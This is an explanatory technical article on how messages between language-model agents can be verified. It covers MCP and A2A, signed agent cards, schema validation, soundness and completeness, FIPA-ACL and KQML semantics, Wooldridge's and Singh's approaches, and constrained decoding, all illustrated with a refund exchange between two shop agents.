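# Neuro-symbolic communication between language-model agents and the verification of their messages

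## What does it mean to verify a message between language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses messages and tool calls. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026), an agent usually receives a goal as text, writes a plan, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, observes the result and plans again. To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured data, typically in JSON (a text format of named fields and values), and ordinary software reads it and runs the tool. Developers combine several agents when parts of a task suit different tools or instructions, or when they want one agent to criticize another's work. The agents must then exchange messages, and one agent often acts on what another tells it.

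Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so an agent that moves money or changes a database at another agent's request needs a way to tell whether the request is good. Verifying a message means establishing that it has a stated property, using a procedure that doesn't rely on the sender's word alone. How fully this can be done depends on the property and on how the sender wrote the message.

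Take two agents at an online shop. Agent A handles complaints and agent B can issue payments. Faulty billing code charged a customer twice for order 81, and A asks B to refund $120. A also claims that a person approved the refund, that the tests passed on the repaired billing code, and that it fetched the order from a named server. A could write all of this as a paragraph of English, and B's language model would have to work out what the paragraph asks for. A could also send a record:

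```json
{
  "performative": "request",
  "action": "refund",
  "order": 81,
  "amount": 120,
  "approved": true,
  "tests": "passed",
  "order_source": "order-server-1",
  "note": "We charged this customer twice and she is upset."
}
```

An ordinary program can look up order 81, compare the amount with the price and refuse the record if a field is missing, but it can do very little with the note. This kind of message is *neuro-symbolic*, meaning that a language model writes or chooses it and part of it has a form and a meaning that an ordinary program can process. The label "request" is the message's *performative*, which marks whether the sender is, for example, requesting, informing or proposing. The agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL already used such labels in the 1990s. The message's *content* is what the sender communicates, apart from the performative, address and signature. The symbolic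 part can be much richer than a flat record. It can be a step in a fixed protocol, a graph query, a logical formula, a signed piece of evidence or a proof, and each allows a different kind of check.

### What MCP and A2A do

A protocol specifies the format, order and meaning of the messages that programs exchange. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* that two agent protocols have the most traction among developers.

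The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools. Its versions are named by date, and the current one, 2026-07-28, is the fifth release according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, still named it as the latest in early September. The client, the software around the model, first requests a list of tools from a server. Each tool has a name, a prose description and an input *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields and types that a message must have. The model picks a tool and fills in the fields, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these calls, requires the server to validate every input. If a tool also has an output schema, the server must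 return results that fit it, and the client should validate them. If an input value is out of range, the server returns an error, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

The July release also removed sessions from the protocol. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is now independent, and a server that needs to connect two calls gives the model an identifier to return with the next call. MCP therefore keeps no record that A looked up order 81 before requesting the refund. If the shop wants the lookup to come first, its own software has to enforce that.

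The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed and later contributed to the Linux Foundation, connects one agent to another. The newest release listed in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) is version 1.0.1, from May 2026. A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A uses four kinds of object. An *agent card* is a JSON file in which a publisher describes its agent. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists a name, a description, a version, network interfaces, capabilities and skills among the required fields. A *message* consists of parts, which hold text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. A *task* is a piece of work with an identifier and a state, and an *artifact* is what the task produces.

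Under A2A, agent A would read B's card, find a refund skill there and send the record as a structured part of a message. B could answer at once or open a task. Predoaia and colleagues describe a life cycle in which the task can pause as "input-required" while B waits for a missing detail, or as "auth-required" while it waits for authorization, and ends as completed, cancelled, failed or rejected. They built the same group of agents on both MCP and A2A. They found that MCP was simpler to implement but left conversation state and task handling to the application, while A2A supplied both but was much more complex to implement. They present this as experience from a single narrow task, drafting software models.

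A2A also lets a publisher sign its agent card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the signature as a JSON Web Signature, a standard format for signing data. The publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that two cards with the same content have the same bytes. It then signs the result with a private key. The client puts its copy into the same form, fetches the public key identified in the signature, and uses that key to check the signature against the copy. The Agentic AI Foundation demonstrates this procedure step by step. The check fails if anyone has altered the card's content.

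*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the gateway vendor API7, points out that the client also needs a trust policy that sets out which signers to accept, where to get their keys, and how to handle revoked keys. Without such a policy, an impostor could sign a forged card with its own key, and the signature would pass verification. Even a genuine signature covers only the card, not the messages that B sends afterwards. It also doesn't prove that the card's claims are true, such as a claim that B handles refunds accurately.

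Neither protocol tests whether content is true. The field "approved": true fits any schema that calls for a true-or-false value there, whether or not anyone gave approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse tool calls, and an ordinary call carries no proof that a person reviewed it. The claim about the named server is also unverified. MCP's *mcp types*, the reference for the official Python toolkit, describes the identity that a server attaches to its results as "self-reported and unverified", suitable for display and logging but never for security. B could not consult a reliable history of A's actions either, since Kang and Diponegoro found no tamper-evident log in the A2A specification or the previous version of MCP.

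Researchers have classified the protocols in several ways, and the gap appears in most of these classifications. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides agent communication into a communication layer (whether the bytes arrive), a syntactic layer (whether the receiver can parse them) and a semantic layer (whether both sides mean the same thing). Across 18 protocols, it found increasingly mature support for the first two layers but little for clarification, shared context or verification. In the paper's example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, while MCP and A2A deliver the instruction correctly but have no built-in step for asking.

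Sander and colleagues classify nine protocols by who the agent communicates with, what the messages carry, whether state persists, how agents find each other and how flexible the schemas are. None of these criteria concerns whether a receiver can check what it reads. Kang and Diponegoro looked for six governance functions in five protocols, and no protocol had a rule for voting, preserving dissent or passing a decision up to a human authority.

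### Five questions about one refund

When B receives A's record, the easiest thing to check is whether it is well formed. B's software compares the record with the schema and confirms that the order number is an integer, the amount is a number and no required field is missing. But suppose A gets no answer in time and sends the request again after B has already paid. The duplicate passes the same check, and if B acts on it, the customer gets the money twice.

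To catch the duplicate, B needs a rule about sequences, for example that a refund request may come only after a lookup of the order and never after a payment. A program that tracks earlier events can then check whether each new message is allowed at that point. A message can satisfy the rule and still be entirely false. For example, A's model may have written `"approved": true` because refund requests in its instructions usually include that line, even though nobody at the shop had seen the case.

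A message's content is supported if it agrees with the *evidence*, meaning records made by a party other than the sender that the receiver can check against a claim. To check A's three claims, B would look for an entry in the approval system, a log from the machine that ran the tests, and a log from the order server that shows A's request. Suppose all three exist, and the approval entry reads "order 81, amount 120", exactly like A's message. The evidence check correctly passes the amount because the two numbers match. But the payment system counts in cents, and the employee who approved the refund saw 120 on a screen and took it for dollars, so the message now instructs B to pay $1.20 instead of $120.

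That failure is one of *faithfulness*, the agreement in meaning between a formal statement and the words or intentions behind it. The claim about the tests can go wrong in the same way. If the shop's software defines "passed" as "no test failed", the claim is true even on a day when no test ran. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call a valid result about the wrong statement a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. They also cite an objection from Chan and colleagues that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. For example, "a person approved it" is true even if that person was the customer.

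Even if the employee meant $120 and the record asks for $120, the refund can still be a mistake. For example, the customer's bank may have reversed the duplicate charge yesterday, before anyone at the shop knew. Whether the action was right depends on facts outside the records and on what the shop counts as right. The shop can write part of that standard down as a *specification*, a formal statement of what an output or action must satisfy, such as "refunds on an order never exceed payments on it". A program can then check B's action against this rule, but people still have to judge anything the rule leaves out.

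Predoaia and colleagues built a system with a similar division. One agent drafts a model of some domain in a formal modeling language, and a parser checks the draft and returns any errors. Only a draft that parses goes on to a second supervisor, which checks whether it covers the requirements in the original description. The second supervisor is a language model with a few examples of the notation in its prompt, so its approval may be right but is not guaranteed to be.

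### Soundness, completeness, decidability and the trusted base

A check is *sound* if it never accepts something that lacks the stated property, and *complete* if it accepts everything that has the property. Suppose the property is that a refund does not exceed what the customer paid. A check that compares the refund with the list price is unsound, since it would accept a $120 refund for a customer who paid $90 after a discount. Another check uses the payment record but refuses every order with a discount because it cannot add discounts up. This check is sound because it never accepts an excessive refund, but incomplete because it rejects some valid ones.

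Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that refuses every message, for example, is sound. For a payment agent, an incomplete check is usually better than an unsound one, because a person can review the refusals, whereas the money from a wrongly accepted refund is gone. Some verification tools work this way. Kekatos and colleagues describe methods that return either a guarantee about a neural network or the answer "unknown", and call them "incomplete, never unsound".

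Testing can show that a check is unsound, but establishing that it is sound takes an argument about how it works, because soundness covers every possible input. VeriFin, a system in the same survey, compares financial claims with filed data using a solver, a program that works out whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. This result is good evidence about similar claims, but it does not establish that VeriFin's check is sound.

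A question is *decidable* if an algorithm exists that always halts with the right answer. Whether A's record has an integer in the order field is decidable and quick to check. If A had sent a program for B to run, and B had wanted to know whether such programs finish on every possible order, no algorithm could have answered for all of them; this is Turing's halting problem. Decidable questions can still take a long time to answer. The latest MCP release lets tool schemas use the full JSON Schema vocabulary, which includes ways to combine schemas and refer from one to another. The changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists resource limits in the same entry, because a schema with many nested combinations can take a long time to validate.

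The *trusted base* of a check consists of the components that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. For the form of A's record, these are only the parser, the validator, B's copy of the schema and the computer they run on. A's language model is not among them, so the validator's result about the fields holds however badly that model behaves. Checking a signed agent card adds the cryptographic library, the source of the keys and the operator's list of accepted signers. Checking the approval adds the approval system and its login procedure, because anyone who can log in as the employee can make the record show approval. If a language model does the checking, as the second supervisor does in the system of Predoaia and colleagues, the trusted base also includes that model, which sometimes makes confident errors.

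### Checks a receiver can repeat

Kekatos and colleagues criticize automated fact-checkers because many return only a label, true or false, with no record of which document the verdict was based on or what would have changed it. A confident mistake therefore looks the same as a correct answer. They want each label to come with a *warrant*, a separate object that states what the method guaranteed and on what grounds, and that can be checked on its own. They count a method as formal if it produces something that a second, independent tool could check, such as a chain of logical rules that leads to the verdict. An attention map, which shows the words that a neural network weighted most, does not meet this test.

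By this test, if A reports only that it checked order 81 and found nothing wrong with the refund, its message is a bare label. If a third agent reads the message and agrees, B has two labels. A reputation score has the same weakness. Kekatos and colleagues contrast it with a warrant and call it a bare verdict on the source instead of on the claim. If a registry rates A 4.9 out of 5, B cannot replay the calculation for this refund from that score or find the past case that moved it. The rating may well predict A's behavior, but B has to accept it on trust.

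The survey distinguishes five kinds of object that do give a second party something to check. Each rests on an assumption, and each can be perfectly valid and useless if the assumption fails. Carried over to the refund, they look like this:

| What B receives | In the refund | What must hold | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A derivation | The steps from the refund rules and the order record to "this refund is allowed" | The formal rules mean what the written policy means | The steps are valid and answer a different question |
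| A witness or counterexample | Two records that cannot both be true, such as a refund dated before its payment | The formal model matches the world | The conflict lies in the model, not in the records |
| A guarantee over a declared set of inputs | No substitution from a given list of synonyms changes how B's classifier reads the note | The set covers what an attacker would try | The attacker does something outside the set |
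| A bound on a probability | At most 1 in 100 accepted refunds is wrong | The model behind the number fits measured behavior | Nobody calibrated the model |
| A verdict on one run | In this exchange, no payment came before an approval | The system records every relevant event | The log omits the event that mattered |

Signatures are a boundary case in the survey, which includes cryptographic records of origin because others can check them, although they fall outside a textbook definition of formal methods. If the employee signs the approval, B can check that this key signed these bytes, and an auditor can repeat the check a year later, but no calculation can show whether the employee read the request first. A single line of a message often contains both something B can check and something it must take on trust. A protocol designer can considerably reduce what B must take on trust, for instance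 by having A send the order server's signed reply instead of A's own statement about it.

Such checks are hard to combine. Kekatos and colleagues coded 121 works and found that every guarantee covers a single component. They found no framework that combines these guarantees into one covering the whole process behind a verdict. B can know that a record fits its schema, that it came at an allowed point and that a certain key signed the approval. These results establish that the employee approved this refund, on this order, for this reason, only if someone has also shown that the three checks concern the same request and read its fields in the same way.

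## Why were the first agent languages so hard to verify?

In the 1990s, researchers tried to make agents' messages checkable by defining each kind of message in formal logic. In principle, anyone could then work out whether an agent had used a message correctly. But the definitions described what the sender believed and intended, which nobody could establish by reading its code or watching its messages.

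### Messages as actions

The two main languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, grew out of speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that J. L. Austin and John Searle developed in books published in 1962 and 1969. The theory starts from the idea that people act by speaking. A customer who writes "please refund me" makes a request, whether or not the shop pays, and could make the same request by writing "I would like my money back". A human reader has to infer the kind of act from the wording. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, explain that agent languages remove this step by stating the kind of act in the message itself, as the performative.

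KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of an American research program, the Knowledge Sharing Effort. An agent uses KQML's `tell` performative to change what the receiver believes, and `achieve` to change the receiver's goals. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was a standards body registered in Geneva. Its language, FIPA-ACL, closely resembles KQML but has its own set of performatives, which numbered 22 in the December 2002 standard.

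Both languages put the performative and the addresses in an outer layer and the content in an inner one, which uses a logical language. Suppose agent B has asked agent A whether anyone approved the refund on order 81. In FIPA's style, A could answer like this:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name agent-A)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name agent-B))
  :content "((approved order81 120))"
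  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology shop-refunds
  :protocol fipa-query
  :conversation-id agent-B-0042
  :in-reply-to question-7)
```

FIPA (2002) requires only one field in every message, the performative, which here is `inform`. A message may omit the sender field to keep the sending agent anonymous, and the receiver field can list several agents. The content is a proposition, here that the relation "approved" holds between order 81 and the amount 120. The language field names the logic the content is written in, and the ontology field names the vocabulary that gives "approved" and "order81" their meaning.

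The last three fields place the message in an exchange. A is following FIPA's protocol for questions in the conversation B opened under a unique identifier, and is answering the message B labeled "question-7". The standard has four more fields, for redirecting replies, naming the encoding, labeling a message so others can refer to it, and setting a time by which the sender would like an answer.

An ordinary parser can check the message's form, and the shop can use the ontology field to record that amounts are in dollars. But FIPA left the receiver to interpret the content, and warned that an expression may refer to different things for the sender and the receiver.

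### What an inform message means

FIPA also defined what it means to send each performative. In its library of communicative acts, FIPA (2002) treats `agree`, for example, as an `inform` about the sender's own intention, and spells out two conditions. For a sender *i*, a receiver *j* and a content *p*, they are:

```
Precondition:      B_i p  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)
Rational effect:   B_j p
```

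B_i p means that *i* believes *p*. Bif_j p means that *j* already has a belief about whether *p* is true, and Uif_j p means that *j* leans one way without being sure. So agent A may inform agent B of the approval only if A believes that someone approved the refund and doesn't think that B already has a view on whether they did. The rational effect is what the sender hopes to achieve, which here is for B to believe that the refund was approved.

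The second half of the precondition stops agents from sending redundant messages, but it also makes the right performative depend on what A believes about B's beliefs. If A thinks B is unsure about the approval, A should use the performative `confirm` instead.

KQML's definitions are similar. In the version by Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin that Vieira and colleagues reproduce, an agent may `tell` another agent a statement only if the sender believes the statement and knows that the receiver wants to know what the sender believes. Afterwards the receiver knows that the sender believes the statement, but not necessarily that it is true.

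FIPA made its definitions binding. An agent doesn't have to support `inform`, but an agent that does must use it as defined. An agent therefore violates the standard if it reports an approval it doesn't believe was given, but not if it agrees to pay a refund and then changes its mind, because `agree` only reports what the agent intended when it sent the message.

### Wooldridge's verification problem

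Michael Wooldridge asked how anyone could find out whether an agent follows such definitions. His paper *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) formally describes a system of agents, including each agent's program and possible local states, a language for messages, a second language for stating what messages mean, and functions that connect them. Each message corresponds to a condition in the second language. For an `inform`, this is the sincerity condition that the sender believes *p*. A program conforms if it meets the matching condition whenever it sends a message. The semantics is *verifiable* if an algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the program conforms.

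Checking whether an agent is sincere then becomes ordinary program verification, with the sincerity condition as the specification. Compliance with KQML and FIPA-ACL cannot be verified this way because nobody has defined when an arbitrary program believes something. Suppose A's program has a variable called `approved` with the value true. That value may record what the program found in the approval system, or it may be a default or just the value the program is about to send. FIPA's logic has no rule for deciding which parts of a program's memory count as beliefs. Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software that a developer wraps in new code so that it can exchange KQML messages. No one can prove that this software is sincere, because "it believes *p*" does not refer to any fact about its code.

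Even a definition of belief would not have been enough to verify FIPA messages, because FIPA states its conditions in a logic that combines beliefs, intentions and statements about all objects of a kind. Wooldridge showed that questions in this logic are undecidable in general.

An outside observer has even less evidence of what an agent believes. One agent might look up every approval before reporting it, while another always reports an approval without looking. On a day when the employee approves every refund, the two send identical messages. Singh (2000) adds in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even someone who knows exactly how an agent works can't use the available theories of belief and intention to identify a single set of beliefs for it.

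In practice, developers could use FIPA's message format without its semantics. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, JADE, a platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the semantics into account. At its basic level, the add-on stops an agent from sending an `inform` whose content is an action instead of a proposition, but this check does not detect insincere messages.

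Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate had drawn attention away from practical issues that developers needed to settle before they could build robust systems. FIPA advised developers to use its performatives within fixed protocols, and called relying on the semantics alone to run a conversation "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

### Knowledge as a property of program states

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, proposed a repair. He replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that computer scientists already used to analyze distributed systems. An agent's *local state* consists of the point its program has reached and the current values of its variables. If the local state is the same at two moments in a run of the system, the agent has no way to tell those moments apart. The agent *knows p* at a given moment if *p* is true at every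 moment that it cannot tell apart from that one:

```
K_i p holds at moment u  if and only if
p holds at every moment v where agent i is in the same local state as at u
```

In his language, agent *i* may use `inform` to tell another agent *p* only if *i* knows *p*, written K_i p. In a successful exchange the receiver eventually comes to know *p* too, but the language doesn't require this. An agent may ask whether *p* is true only if it doesn't already know. Two other performatives let an agent commit to performing an action before some condition becomes true, or to refraining from an action until then. Both require the agent to know that it will behave as it says.

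Suppose A's program can reach the line that reports an approval only after the approval system returns yes for order 81, and nobody can withdraw an approval. Whenever A is at that line with that answer in memory, the approval exists, so A knows about it and may report it. But if the employee can withdraw the approval, A may still be in the same local state after the approval is gone. A therefore doesn't know that the approval stands, and its program fails the test even though it checked. FIPA's definition would have allowed the message as long as A believed it. Wooldridge's rule is stricter because an agent can believe something false but cannot know it.

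Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program. It sets a variable *x* to 5 and promises not to announce that *x* is greater than 6 until *x* equals 7. It then adds 1 to *x* repeatedly and makes the announcement once *x* passes 6. The program can reach the announcement only when *x* is 7, so it knows that what it announces is true, and it has kept its promise. A verifier proves this by translating the program into logical formulas and deriving the rules for the performatives from them.

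For this approach, the verifier needs the agent's complete program, with explicit variables and a defined effect for every step. It also needs a model of the other programs involved, since whether an approval exists depends on the approval system, not on A. The content of each message must be a formula of the logic, and the sender must wait until the receiver has taken the message.

Even with all of this, no algorithm can decide every case. Wooldridge's variables can hold any natural number, which is enough to encode any computation, so deciding whether a program ever reaches a certain line amounts to solving the halting problem. The 1998 paper avoided this by using simpler logics, in which conformance is decidable but co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, which automatically tests finite-state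 systems against a formula.

Vieira and colleagues instead worked with AgentSpeak, a programming language in which every agent has an explicit list of beliefs and a library of plans. Earlier work had already defined precisely when an AgentSpeak agent believes or intends something, so they could specify how each incoming message changes the agent's beliefs and plans. They acknowledge that the result formally covers only agents written in AgentSpeak. An online shop could require its own agents to use the language, but not a bank's or a supplier's.

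### Public commitments

Munindar Singh's solution was to define messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. He argued that people already treat many acts this way. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the person meant, and pressing "submit" in an online store authorizes a charge.

Singh writes C(*x*, *y*, *p*) for a commitment by *x*, the debtor, to *y*, the creditor, that *p* holds. Every commitment also belongs to a context *G*, the group or institution within which the agents deal with each other. In the refund example, G is the shop. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he holds that a speaker makes three claims with every message: that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. Each becomes a commitment:

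| Claim | A informs B that a person approved the refund (*p*) | B promises A that it will pay $120 (*p*) | Can an observer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | C(A, B, *p*) | C(B, A, *p* will happen) | Yes, if there are records of approvals and payments |
| Sincerity | C(A, B, A believes *p*) | C(B, A, B intends *p*) | Not reliably |
| Justification | C(A, G, if A informs B of *p*, then *p*) | C(B, G, if B promises *p*, then *p* will happen) | By appeal to the shop as the authority |

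A request works differently, because A cannot bind B just by asking. B becomes committed to paying if it accepts, or if the shop already has a rule that B must honor A's requests. Singh calls such a rule a *metacommitment*, a commitment about other commitments.

Suppose B promises to pay A the $120 by Friday. The promise creates a commitment with B as debtor and A as creditor. If the payment goes through on Thursday, B has discharged the commitment. B may also cancel the commitment, but a metacommitment can limit when B may do so or require a substitute, such as store credit. If Friday passes without payment or a valid cancellation, B has violated the commitment.

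Singh's formula for a promise requires only that *p* happen at some point, with no deadline. Without a deadline, an observer could confirm that B had kept the promise but could never show that B had broken it, because B might still pay tomorrow.

An observer can follow all this using the messages, the shop's rules and the records of what happened, without access to either agent's code. The observer keeps a list of open commitments and updates it with each message or payment. With this list, how the agents reached a commitment matters less. If B offers the refund before A asks for it, B has the same commitment as if A had asked first, and the exchange can continue from that point.

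The observer still cannot verify sincerity. If A reports, without checking, that the employee approved the refund, and the employee did approve it, A's statement is true and the observer finds nothing wrong. Singh notes that an agent may reveal its insincerity by making contradictory statements at about the same time, but he concludes that agents in open systems cannot safely determine whether others are sincere. He keeps the sincerity commitments in his semantics but doesn't rely on them to check protocols.

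Commitments also don't prevent false statements or the losses they cause. If B pays because A reported an approval that doesn't exist, the record shows that A is answerable for the false statement, but the money has already gone. B can avoid the loss only by checking the approval before it pays.

### Agents without explicit beliefs

Language models bring Wooldridge's problem back in a harder form. The central complaint of *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) is that older agents had explicit beliefs, goals and rules that a verifier could examine, while a language model has no explicit representation of commitments, beliefs or intentions. An AgentSpeak agent stores its belief about order 81 as an entry in a list, but in a language model whatever corresponds to that belief is spread over billions of numbers. Seeing an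 agent follow a protocol today gives no assurance that it will do so in its next turn.

In principle, Wooldridge's definition of knowledge still applies. The agent's local state would include the model's parameters and all the text it is working from. But a verifier would have to show that the agent never reports an approval unless that text contains a genuine one, whatever else the text contains. Existing methods for verifying neural networks fall far short of covering every text that a large model can take as input.

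Ordinary code around the model can make some messages verifiable. If A's code releases the message "approved" only when it holds a matching reply from the approval system, a verifier can apply Wooldridge's method to that code and ignore the model. This works for a structured field with a fixed meaning, but not for a free-text note, where the model can claim an approval in any number of ways.

Nieves and colleagues propose to check the conversation itself. A verifying agent questions the language-model agent, or watches it talk to a person, and records each assertion as an argument with supporting reasons and a conclusion. A translation step turns the arguments into logical rules. The verifying agent then combines these rules with the rules of the dialogue and a list of required properties, and tests whether a contradiction follows.

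For instance, A might assert that the customer is owed a refund because the charge appears twice, and later that B should pay without waiting for approval because the customer is owed a refund. Each statement is consistent with a shop rule that a double charge alone must never lead to an unapproved payment, but the check would find that the two together contradict it.

A contradiction doesn't show whether the agent broke a dialogue rule, contradicted itself or violated a required property, or whether the property itself is badly written. An agent that consistently repeated the same false claim about an approval would produce no contradiction, so it would pass. The whole method depends on translating the model's sentences into logic, which the paper lists as an open problem. It is a position paper with no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often the method would catch a real error.

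The paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. The lack of explicit beliefs is a serious obstacle for FIPA's semantics, and for any attempt to apply Wooldridge's repair directly to a model. It matters much less for Singh's semantics, which never required a commitment to exist inside the agent. The shop can keep the list of commitments itself, whatever the model represents, but it needs a clear way to tell when B has made a promise. Two readers may disagree about whether "I'll see what I can do about the $120" is a promise, but they have no reason to disagree about a record with the performative "promise", an amount and a date.

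### What FIPA-ACL, MCP and A2A leave formal

MCP and A2A, the protocols that language-model agents commonly use now, make different parts of a message formal:

| | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | One of 22 performatives | A call to a named tool | A message or a task, with no performative |
| Content | An expression in a formal language, with a named vocabulary | Values that fit the tool's schema | Text, bytes, links or structured data |
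| Place in the exchange | A named protocol and a conversation identifier | No built-in link between calls | A task with an identifier and a state |
| What sending the message implies | Beliefs and intentions, defined in logic | No formal definition | No formal definition |

Newer protocols such as MCP and A2A leave out FIPA-ACL's conditions on what an agent believes, which nobody could test. An MCP server can reject a call with a missing order number without its designers having to specify the caller's beliefs. But MCP relies on a prose description to convey what a tool does, and the model may misread it. A2A doesn't require agents to label a message as a promise or a report.

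The missing performative matters most when something goes wrong. If B accepts the refund as an A2A task and never pays, the task's state shows the progress B reported. A2A does not define whether accepting the task committed B to paying, to whom, or by when. The shop can add its own rule, such as one that commits B to paying the stated amount within two days of accepting a refund task. It can then check its payment records to see whether B met the commitment.

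## Can the form of a message be guaranteed, and at what cost?

The shop can hold B to a promise only if its software can read the promise, and language models don't reliably produce readable records. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to answer questions in JSON or one of three other formats. Only 55.7% of the outputs fitted the requested format. B can reject a malformed record and ask A to try again. A's developers can also prevent malformed records with *constrained decoding*, which excludes, at each step of generation, the tokens that would break a given grammar or schema.

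### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before that choice.

Before generation starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts. It then turns the grammar into an automaton, which has states and a rule for which characters lead from one state to another. For A's refund record, one state means "expecting an opening brace" and another means "inside the order number". If the format allows nesting to any depth, the automaton must also track which brackets are still open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes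 the next step, in which a parser reads what the model has written so far and returns the tokens that may come next.

Suppose A has written the record as far as `"amount":` and the schema calls for a number. With invented probabilities, the next step could look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `120` | 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `12` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
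| `"` | 0.15 | No, it would start a text value | 0 |
| `about` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The software sets the probability of every inadmissible token to zero, which is called masking. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.80, so the software divides each by 0.80 to make them sum to 1. It then picks a token, moves the automaton to its new state and computes the next mask. The marker that ends the output becomes admissible only once the record is complete.

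Tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain the last digit of an amount and the comma after it, while another contains half a field name. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly lower accuracy if the software enforcing the grammar handles it badly, for example by forcing the model to build a word from unusual tokens.

The software also needs the model's probabilities at every step. In 2023 that ruled out OpenAI's hosted models, which developers could use only through the company's servers. Providers now run constrained decoding themselves, although two of the three in Lee and colleagues' tests offered it only for JSON. The same kind of mask can prevent the model from choosing a tool that a protocol forbids at a given point.

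### What the guarantee covers

If the model completes its output under a correct mask, the output fits the grammar. This holds for any model and any prompt, even one that contains an attacker's instructions, because the mask depends only on the grammar and the text so far. The guarantee requires trusting the software that translates the schema and computes the masks.

Masking guarantees the format only if generation completes. With masking on, Lee and colleagues found that only 92.2% of outputs fitted the format. One likely reason is that some outputs reached the length limit before the closing brace. Generation can also get stuck when no admissible token exists. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that simple masking assumes there is always at least one, and that software without this assurance must be able to go back and try another path.

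B cannot tell from a record whether A used constrained decoding, so B still has to run its own validator. Constrained decoding spares B some rejections, but the guarantee B relies on comes from its own check. The following record fits the schema perfectly, and its content is wrong:

```json
{
  "performative": "request",
  "action": "refund",
  "order": 18,
  "amount": 1200,
  "approved": true,
  "tests": "passed",
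  "order_source": "order-server-1",
  "note": "Duplicate charge."
}
```

A has swapped the digits of the order number, added a zero to the amount and reported an approval that nobody gave. A tighter schema could catch the first two errors by allowing only the customer's own order numbers and capping the amount at what she paid, but it couldn't catch the false approval. If a field allows only true or false, the mask also forces the model to output one of them even when A lacks the information to choose, so a careful designer would add a third value, "unknown".

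### How masking distorts the choice between valid messages

Suppose A's record can begin with either "refund", which requires an approval number in the next field, or "escalate", which passes the case to a person and needs only a note. A's model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 and "escalate" 0.1, but A has found no approval. After "refund", the unconstrained model would write something in the form of an approval number only one time in ten. Otherwise it would write something like "none yet", which the schema forbids. After "escalate", anything it writes is valid.

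```
Without constraints:
  refund, valid       0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
  escalate, valid     0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10
  refund, invalid     0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Among valid messages only:
  P(refund | valid) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 0.47

With step-by-step masking:
  P(refund) = 0.90
```

With masking, 90% of A's messages are refund requests, compared with about 47% if A generated messages freely and kept only the valid ones. Both actions can lead to a valid message, so the mask doesn't affect A's choice between them. Once A has chosen "refund", the mask blocks "none yet" and allows only text in the form of an approval number, so A writes a number where it would usually have written "none yet".

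The mask checks only whether a valid ending exists and ignores how likely the model is to write one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example with 17 valid strings to which the model assigns equal probability. Each should come up one time in 17, but masking produces one of them half the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the undistorted target as one that keeps the model's own ratio between any two valid outputs. For the refund and the escalation, that ratio is 0.09 to 0.10.

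A can reach this target by generating messages without constraints and discarding invalid ones until it gets a valid one. In the example this takes about five attempts on average, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid message. To reach the target in one pass, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model's unconstrained continuation after that token is valid. That requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical.

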